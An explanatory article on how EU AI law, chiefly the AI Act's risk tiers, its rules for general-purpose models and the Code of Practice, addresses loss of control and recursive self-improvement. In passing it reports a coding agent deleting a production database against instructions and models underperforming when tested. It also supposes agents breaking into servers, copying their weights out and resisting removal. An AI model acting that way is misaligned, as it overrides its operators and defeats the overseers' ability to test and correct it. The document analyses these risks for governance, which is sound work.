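# How AI regulation covers loss of control and self-improving AI

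## What are loss of control and self-improvement, and how is AI regulated by risk?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence largely by risk, so the more harm a system could do, the more the law demands of the company that builds or uses it. Most AI laws developed around products and the people who use them. When a bank uses software to score loan applicants, or someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, lawmakers work out what could go wrong and who should be responsible. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement fit this approach less well. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model or system. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work. Whether a law covers systems that act against their makers' wishes, or mainly people who misuse them, depends on how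 it defines the danger and which event brings its duties into force.

Both dangers arise mainly with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into many products. Developers make these models by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the connections between them until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will do, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A model with tools such as a web browser or a command line can serve as an AI agent, a system that takes actions in the world with limited human oversight.

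### Three definitions of loss of control

The definition with the most legal weight in Europe comes from the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The relevant part, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists loss of control as one of four specified "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, large cyberattacks, and mass manipulation.

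The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a model that staff can shut down but cannot reliably direct meets the definition, even if the loss is temporary. However, signatories agree to settle doubtful cases by the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale, so a single botched task would probably not qualify.

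In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, "with regaining control being either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes the ordinary misbehaviour of present systems, which they treat as a reliability problem. It also excludes what they call passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system resisting it. On evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for active loss of control, but this judgement predates the agent incidents of 2026.

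Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, graded loss of control on a scale instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate economic damage. On their scale, a Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US homeland-security threshold for national-level events.

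The scale is less precise than it looks. Severity and persistence are meant to be separate axes, but Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they used one damage estimate for both, so their graph doesn't distinguish a short disaster from a persistent one of equal cost. All 12 scenarios, which range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, fall above the Deviation line, so none illustrates the mildest grade. Graded scales also differ from one another. Level 5 in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* means that corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale, with limited options for containment, which is well short of extinction.

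Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They argue that this could count as loss of control under the Code's definition but not under the Safety Report's.

| | An agent deletes a database against instructions | People can regain control, but only at enormous cost | Society drifts into dependence on AI |
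|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Arguably counts | Counts | Absent from the causes it lists |
| Bengio and colleagues | Does not count | Counts | Does not count as active loss of control |
| Stix and colleagues | Fits Deviation | Fits Bounded loss of control | Outside the scale |

The middle column was less clear in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, working from that edition, asked whether loss of control would still include cases where recovery is possible but very costly. The main text of the 2026 edition includes these cases.

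If legal duties began only at the Safety Report's threshold, recovery would already be ruinous or impossible, so a law using that definition has to rely on prevention. The Code's wording allows earlier warnings but risks false alarms, which Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". A graded scale looks like the natural compromise, since a law could require reporting of minor events and reserve emergency powers for grave ones, but its grades would need clearer boundaries than anyone has yet drawn.

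### Who intends the harm?

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended, for example by giving misleading medical advice or producing faulty code, but people can still stop it and repair the damage. Loss of control can also happen without anyone intending it, but the people responsible can no longer stop or correct the system. Bengio and colleagues classify the risks in much the same way, placing AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability.

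The cause of loss of control that researchers discuss most is misalignment, a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. It can arise from training choices that seem harmless. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and during training nobody could have detected this from its score. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction in a system with enough access could also trigger loss of control, even without an unintended goal.

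Cases cannot always be classified by intent. Bengio and colleagues note that a person could design or instruct a system to escape human control out of malice, a belief that less human control would be better, or ethical concern for the system itself. They say it is highly uncertain how common such motives are. A deliberate act of this kind may leave nobody in control, including the person who started it.

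The distinction still matters for how a law is designed. Against misuse, a legislature can punish the attacker, and it can require developers to screen users or train models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures do little when there is no attacker. The law then has to address what access developers or operators give a system, how they test and monitor it, and whether they can shut it down in time.

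### AI that builds AI

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of designing, training or improving AI systems while people remain involved to some degree. For example, a model writes training code and runs fifty experiments at an engineer's request, and the engineer picks the results that go into the next model. The process becomes recursive self-improvement if the model makes that choice itself and trains a better successor, which then runs the next round, with people doing little or nothing.

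Sources define recursive self-improvement slightly differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and separates this from the growing share of development work that the company already delegates to AI. Anthropic judges that the technology has not reached that point and will not necessarily reach it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), describes the end point as each version of Claude, the company's model, building the next without human involvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* instead emphasises compounding, in which a system improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A company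 whose engineers approve every step might run such a loop without meeting Anthropic's definition.

Regulating the transition by law would also require a way to observe it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, identifies measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the most neglected part of the field.

Recursive self-improvement is a process, and loss of control is one possible result. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that each generation of a self-improving system might also refine the definition of "better" that its makers use to judge the next. After a few generations, the system could differ greatly from the one people originally tested. If the loop runs faster than people can review it, they keep their formal authority but lose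 much of their actual control. A system that does AI research may also be able to change the training and testing procedures that people would use to catch a problem.

Loss of control and self-improvement can each occur without the other. People who can inspect each generation of models and halt the self-improvement loop have kept control, however little of the research they do themselves. An agent could escape control without improving any model, by copying itself to outside servers and resisting removal. Consistent with this, the Code of Practice lists self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, among the possible sources of loss of control.

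Most of this work would take place through internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model or system inside the company, whether or not it is ever released. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define loss of control in this setting as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is useful because a shutdown that comes too late to prevent the harm does not count as control. They stress that control can also be lost gradually, without a single dramatic failure. They modelled a generic AI company from public documents and found no named person or body with the authority to pause or restrict its systems. Real companies may well have one without disclosing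 it, but a regulator could not tell from what they publish.

### Use-based and capability-based rules

Legislators have two main ways to decide which AI the law should cover. One is a use-based law, which sorts systems by the job they do. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other software largely alone. The reasoning is that harm depends on context. The same model may write a birthday poem in one product and reject job applicants in another, and only the second use needs close supervision.

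A capability-based law regulates a model according to what it can do, even before anyone has decided how it will be used. The AI Act also takes this approach in its separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and US state laws on "frontier developers" are similar. Because capability is hard to measure, these laws commonly use training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days.

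Training compute is easy to count, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, but it becomes a worse measure of danger over time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to some 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update it and explore measures based on capability. The threshold can also miss important models. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after initial training and from extra computation while a model is answering, and a count of training operations leaves out the computation used while answering.

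Direct tests of capability can understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly detect when they are being tested, and that in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. This is a problem for legal thresholds based on test results, but not for those based on compute.

Capability-based and use-based rules each address only part of what makes loss of control possible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: a system must have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Capability-based rules address the first condition. Use-based rules come closer to addressing the third, because they classify a system by where it works and what depends on it. But that classification no longer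 fits if the system leaves the use its operator chose, as when an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's servers. Neither kind of rule is triggered by propensity, though a company already covered by a capability-based law may have to test for it.

Under both designs, many duties depend on "placing on the market", which is when a developer first makes a model or system available in the EU. A rule that starts at that point can cover a very capable model but do little to constrain it during months of internal use before then.

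### Three test cases

In the misuse case, a person uses a released model to carry out an attack. For example, a criminal group might have a publicly available model find a weakness in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it. The group intends the harm, and the model does what the group asks.

In the escape case, an AI agent acts on outside systems against its instructions, either during a test or in ordinary use. For example, it might break into another company's servers because that helps it complete its task, and its operator may learn of the intrusion only afterwards.

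In the self-improvement case, an unreleased model does most of the work of building its successor inside one company. It writes the code, runs the experiments and evaluates the results, while a small staff supervises. No customer has access to either model, and nothing has gone wrong yet.

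## Do the AI Act's risk tiers reach systems that escape human control?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface, so an agent that browses the web and runs code is normally a system with a model inside it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its published FAQ that the Act has no separate category for agents and that both sets of rules can apply to them. The Act sorts systems into tiers by risk, and a system's tier determines most of what its maker and users must do.

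### The four tiers

Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier, including social scoring, some kinds of manipulation, and the use of software to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the ban to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The new bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues.

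None of the Act's bans concerns a system that resists shutdown, copies itself or builds a better version of itself. The closest is the ban on manipulation, which covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, even unintentionally. But it applies only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it would not necessarily cover an agent that misled its supervisors to avoid a shutdown. The new ban on sexual images applies even when the provider never intended such images, if the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for agents that break out of their operators' restrictions, but have not done so.

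Under Article 6, an AI system can fall into the second tier, high risk, in two ways. The first is by being a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To qualify the second way, a system must match a listed use, not just work in one of these areas.

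The third tier carries the transparency duties of Article 50, which cover deepfakes as well as chatbots. All other systems are minimal risk and have almost no duties. An estimate made when the Commission was preparing its original proposal put 85% of AI systems in this group. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) counts only three tiers, because some legal scholars deny that transparency is a distinct level of risk. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants could be subject to both transparency and high-risk duties.

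### Why autonomy does not decide the tier

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the intended purpose determines whether a system falls under Annex III, and human involvement has no effect.

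The Commission wants to stop companies from leaving the high-risk tier by adding an employee who clicks "approve". By the same logic, removing the employee does not move a system up a tier. An agent that works unsupervised for a week is in the same tier as an assistant that suggests one line of code at a time, if the provider intends both for writing software.

Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A general coding or research agent could therefore be high-risk because its provider markets it broadly, while a more autonomous agent marketed for narrower uses would not be. The guidelines are a non-binding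 draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission addresses agents specifically when several components work together. If one component reads applications and another ranks them, the provider must classify the combination as a whole and cannot exempt the reading component as a clerical tool. This closes a loophole, but the combination is still high-risk only if the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose that somebody intended.

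Among the Act's use-based categories, critical infrastructure comes closest to covering loss of control. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in running electricity, gas or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The Omnibus excludes tools used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that controls pressure in a gas network would therefore probably be high-risk. But breaking into the network from outside would not make an agent high-risk, because nobody intended it for that use.

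Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas. AI research is not one of them, so the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to make it a high-risk area.

### The duties closest to loss of control

Several of the duties that apply to high-risk systems are relevant to human control. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse that arises from interaction with other AI systems. For example, a job applicant's AI agent might hide instructions in a CV to make a hiring system rank it higher.

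When an operator uses an agent properly and it breaks its instructions anyway, the failure could count as a foreseeable risk of normal use, though not as misuse. The European Union lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. As more such cases become public, providers will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen one. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. A provider could therefore argue that the duty does not cover a form of misalignment with no known remedy, which would exclude some of the most worrying cases.

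Article 14 is the most direct provision on human control. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. Oversight must also match the system's level of autonomy, even though autonomy did not affect its risk tier. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

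Human oversight under Article 14 works only if a person sees the problem in time and the system stops when told to. An overseer can reject a bad ranking of job applicants before anyone acts on it, but may be unable to follow an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. A stop button on the operator's computer will not halt a copy of the system running on somebody else's server. Article 14 does not expressly require the provider to test whether a system would evade oversight. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" without such a test, but that would be an interpretation of a general word.

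Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system as inputs. A recruitment tool could create such a loop if it learned from records of past hires, many of whom it had shortlisted itself, because its early biases would shape its later training data. This rule is much narrower than a rule on self-improvement would be. A model that writes the training code for a separate, more capable model does not create this kind of loop unless its biased outputs return as its own inputs.

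Article 15's cybersecurity duty mainly concerns attacks on the system by outsiders, rather than attacks the system itself carries out. Its robustness duty is broader and covers errors that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. Article 15 relies less than Article 14 on a person watching in real time, but it still needs engineers able to find and correct weaknesses.

Finally, if someone substantially modifies a high-risk system, it needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment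 itself.

If a company replaced the model inside a recruitment agent with a much more capable one, it might well have to reassess the agent. But reassessment depends on someone noticing the change and comparing the new system with the old one. When an agent alters its own tools or instructions during a task, the provider may not learn of it until later. And if the system was never high-risk, there is no earlier assessment to repeat.

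### One agent, two jobs

A hypothetical AI agent can read files, run code and use the web. Its maker markets it only for programming and clearly excludes high-risk uses. A retailer uses it to rank job applicants, and an AI developer uses it to write training code for its next model.

| | Ranking job applicants | Writing training code |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | High risk (employment) | Minimal risk |
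| Before use | Risk management, data checks, logging, documentation, conformity assessment and registration | No high-risk duties |
| Human oversight | Trained overseers who can override or stop the agent | Left to the company |
| After a substantial modification | New conformity assessment | No duty to reassess |
| High-risk duties begin | 2 December 2027 | Never, for this use |

The retailer cannot avoid the high-risk tier by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a ranking tool whose scores recruiters can override, and classify it as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The Act lets providers exempt some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a standard format. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempted, and scoring applicants' suitability is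 profiling.

The retailer gave the agent a new, high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 it also becomes the agent's provider and takes on the duties in the table. The agent's original maker clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system, so under the Omnibus it need not give the retailer documentation or help it comply. If the maker had marketed the agent for every kind of office work, it would probably have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The AI developer would then have received a product with built-in oversight features, even though its own use of the agent carries little risk under the Act.

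The AI Act's tiers treat an agent that ranks job applicants as riskier than one that writes training code. That order is correct if the concern is discrimination, because a biased ranking can deny people jobs, whereas a bug in training code usually wastes computing time. For loss of control, the order should arguably be reversed. The recruitment agent needs access to little more than CVs, while the coding agent may have access to large computing clusters and to the tests that people use to judge the next model.

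### Later dates and no agreed measure of risk

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change, so most of its other provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

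If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off for existing systems, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may not last long for agents, because their developers update them often, but providers will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

A separate criticism is that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity but never explains how to calculate it. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method in any official document, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever measure puts their system in a lower tier.

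The missing method matters especially for rare disasters. Suppose one system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing €1 million of damage, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing €10 billion. Multiplying probability by severity gives €100,000 for both. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would treat the second system as more serious. But nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a kind of failure that has never happened, so a provider could choose a low figure that would be hard to refute.

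This criticism applies less to the tiers than to the duties within them. A risk score does not determine whether a system falls under Annex III. Under the draft guidelines, the conditions for exemption are a closed list that providers should read narrowly, and there is no separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. A company that wants a lower tier has more to gain by rewriting its description of the system's intended purpose. The lack of a method matters more under Article 9, where a provider must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

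### Did lawmakers leave this risk to another chapter?

Defenders of the Act can reply that the tiers were never meant to deal with loss of control, because a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The European Commission describes its approach to agents similarly. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can lead the Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk, and its provider must then assess and reduce that risk.

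This is a good answer to the complaint that Annex III has no entry for highly autonomous AI. Thousands of products may use the same model, and its developer is better placed than a retailer to test whether it tries to evade control. Having every customer repeat that work would make little sense.

But the model chapter regulates only providers of models. A company that buys an agent and gives it administrator passwords is not a provider, although it decides how much damage the agent could do. If the agent is outside the high-risk tier, Article 14 does not require the company to appoint an overseer either.

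### The three cases under the tiers alone

In the misuse case, the attack itself falls under criminal law, not the tiers. If the maker offered the AI product for almost any purpose, the product would count as high-risk, and from December 2027 Article 9 would require the maker to consider foreseeable misuse of this kind. If the product was an ordinary chatbot and its maker had clearly excluded high-risk uses, the maker would mainly have to tell users that they were dealing with a machine.

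Whether the Act's high-risk duties cover an agent that escapes human control depends on the agent's intended purpose. If a recruitment agent broke into another company's servers, authorities could ask whether its provider had foreseen the risk and whether its overseers could have stopped it. If a coding agent did the same, the duties on risk management and human oversight would not apply. The break-in would not change the coding agent's tier, because reclassification under Article 25 requires a person or company to change the system's purpose. If the break-in happened during testing before release, the Act's research exemptions might exclude even the recruitment agent.

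Annex III does not cover AI research, so the tiers do not require the developer in the self-improvement case to assess the risks, install a way to stop the model or reassess the system when the successor takes over. At most, the developer must support the AI literacy of the staff who supervise the work.

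## What does EU law require of the most capable models?

Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, places its strictest duties on developers of models with systemic risk. These duties apply however a customer uses the model, so a coding agent outside the high-risk tier may run on a model whose developer has to test for loss of control. The Act lists the duties in four short points, and the Code of Practice sets out numbered steps for meeting them.

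### Which models have systemic risk?

Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact that can spread at scale and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission associates systemic risk mainly with the most advanced models "at any given point in time", so an unchanged model could in principle leave the category once others had overtaken it.

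The simplest way for a model to be classified as having systemic risk is to exceed the training compute threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in the 27 July 2026 text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before a large training run starts.

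If a company uses one model to write private training data for the next, the computation spent writing that data counts towards the new model's total, but the computation spent training the older model does not.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but generally not by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still presents a systemic risk, even if the safeguards make that risk acceptable.

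The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* include the training data, the number of users, the tools the model can use and its level of autonomy. But the Commission has to notice the model first. Until the Commission designates the model, a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify anyone or follow the systemic-risk rules, however autonomous the model is.

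When a provider develops several versions from the same large pre-training run, the initial stage of training on a huge body of data, the European Commission treats them as one model, even if they have different product names. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges that this later deadline may therefore cover a version released now, and that telling whether it does may require technical details that the developer has not published.

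### Four duties and one recital

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties for providers of these models:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including risks that stem from the model's development or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
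- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

Providers that release a systemic-risk model openly for anyone to download have the same four duties.

Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions loss of control, though Article 55 does not. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, in which the legislators explain their reasons. Recital 110 lists risks to which "international approaches" had drawn attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves, and models that train other models. EU legislators therefore had both loss of control and an early form of self-improvement in mind when they wrote the Act.

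Recitals are not legally binding. EU courts use them to interpret unclear wording, but cannot use them to contradict an article or create a duty the articles do not contain. The Commission therefore could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110. But if a provider claimed that loss of control was too speculative to be a "possible systemic risk" under Article 55, the Commission could cite the recital as good evidence that the legislators disagreed.

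The recital gives weaker support for regulating models that train other models. It only describes this risk as needing attention, and any particular case would still have to meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. A company could automate half its research without any foreseeable effect on public safety or the EU market, and the recital alone would not make that a systemic risk.

It is also not entirely clear when these duties apply. Recital 114 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*) calls for evaluations, particularly before a model is first placed on the market. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but there is a separate dispute over whether a provider has any duties for a model it never releases.

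### One model through the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, divides the work into ten commitments, most of them with several numbered measures. To see how they fit together, suppose a company that has signed the chapter trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to sell the model in the EU as a coding agent that can use a command line and rent cloud servers.

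The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk (Measure 1.1). The Framework sets out the company's risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It also sets the points during development that trigger quick tests, such as a certain amount of training compute. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy (Measure 1.4).

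Measure 2.1 requires the company to search broadly for risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Whatever it finds, it must also include the Code's four specified risks. Loss of control is one of these, so the company cannot leave it out just because it considers its own model well behaved.

The Code's appendix of risk sources lists model capabilities, model tendencies and circumstances that could lead to loss of control. The capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods, recognising a test, evading human oversight, self-replication and self-improvement, with a separate entry for "capabilities to automate AI research and development". The tendencies include misalignment, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The circumstances include access to tools and computing power,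 and a low level of human oversight. The three lists correspond to the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name in the Safety Report: capability, propensity and opportunity.

Recital 110 lists models training other models as a risk in its own right. Samwald and colleagues took the recital into account, but in the Code they treated such training as a possible source of loss of control. A company that automates its research therefore has to consider whether people could lose control of a model as a result. It does not have to treat faster AI progress itself as a danger unless its broader search for systemic risks identifies it as one.

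**Analysing and testing.** The company develops scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). For example, the coding agent might copy its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to a rented server and keep running there. The company then models how this could happen and estimates its probability and severity (Measures 3.3 and 3.4). The estimate can be a figure or a phrase such as "probability: unlikely", so the Code does not supply the method for calculating risk that Gasiola and colleagues found missing from the Act.

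Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under Appendix 3, testers must draw out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it better tools or further training, and must minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must also test it with the kind of tools it will have in use, since harmless answers in a chat window do not show how a model would act with a command line and a company credit card.

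The testing team should have suitable access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

However, the Code does not prescribe a test for automated AI research, or a score at which it becomes dangerous. The evaluations must suit the systemic risk, which here is loss of control, and the company chooses how much of that work concerns AI research. They must assess capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, where affordances are roughly what a model's access and surroundings allow it to do. A company might therefore argue that it only has to show the model is incapable of escape, without testing whether it would try, but that argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

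**Comparing the results with the tiers.** Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also consider propensities. The model must not have reached at least one of the tiers. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for flawed tests, failed safeguards and later gains in capability.

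For example, the company could put a model in its first tier if it completes research tasks that take an engineer one day, in its second if it runs projects lasting several weeks, and in its third if it trains a better successor with almost no human work. The company might accept a second-tier model only if staff review every change to the training code. If tests put the model near the top of the first tier, the safety margin could justify adding the second-tier safeguards immediately.

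**Deciding whether to proceed.** Under Measure 4.2, the strongest promise in the chapter, signatories will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also hold back the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it, where necessary. Because the promise covers development, a company could not keep it merely by postponing the launch while training the model further.

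**Adding safeguards and security.** Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that withstand deliberate attack. Several of its examples are aimed at users, such as filtering what people type, training the model to refuse requests and giving vetted customers access first. These do little if the model itself departs from its instructions. Other examples address that problem more directly, such as removing training data that could produce bad tendencies and defending against a model that undermines its own safeguards.

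The security rules are more concrete. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Under Appendix 4.4, signatories must isolate models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk of sabotage. Signatories may use other methods if these achieve the same objectives.

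These rules are meant to keep the model's weights from getting out. If an agent attacked another company's server while its own weights stayed in place, that would fall mainly under the safety mitigations. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

By the time it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). The report must also describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Measure 7.1), and how it intends to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months (Measure 7.3). The AI Office can thus learn how far a signatory has automated its research, at least for models that reach the market. For its most capable models, the company must normally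 update the report every six months (Measure 7.6).

Signatories must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation (Measure 8.1). One way to comply is to appoint a senior risk officer who does not also run research or products. But Measure 8.1 does not expressly give that officer the power to stop a model. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this power in public documents and did not find it.

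### How much does the provider decide for itself?

The company in the example makes nearly all of the important decisions itself.

| Decision | What limits the provider's choice | Who else is involved before release |
|---|---|---|
| Which loss-of-control scenarios to study | They must be "appropriate" | Nobody has to approve them |
| How to test the model | Methods must be at least state of the art | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
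| Where the risk tiers lie | They must be measurable, with one not yet reached | The AI Office receives the Framework |
| Whether the risk is acceptable | The provider must give detailed reasons | The AI Office receives the Model Report |
| Whether to release | The risk must be acceptable by the provider's criteria | No approval under the Code |

Suppose a second company trains an identical model but defines only one tier for AI research, which a model reaches when it can build its successor alone. This tier is measurable, and the model has not reached it. The second company could conclude that it needs no extra safeguards, while the first is already reviewing every change to its training code. Both companies could say that they had followed the steps, although the second would still have to justify its criteria, and the AI Office could find the justification poor.

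Outside evaluators limit this freedom only partly, because they test the model but do not decide whether the result is acceptable. A signatory can also do without them if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then take the added uncertainty into account. It can also do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which can be one already on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. A frontier developer would find it hard to use this second exception for a model clearly more capable than the last.

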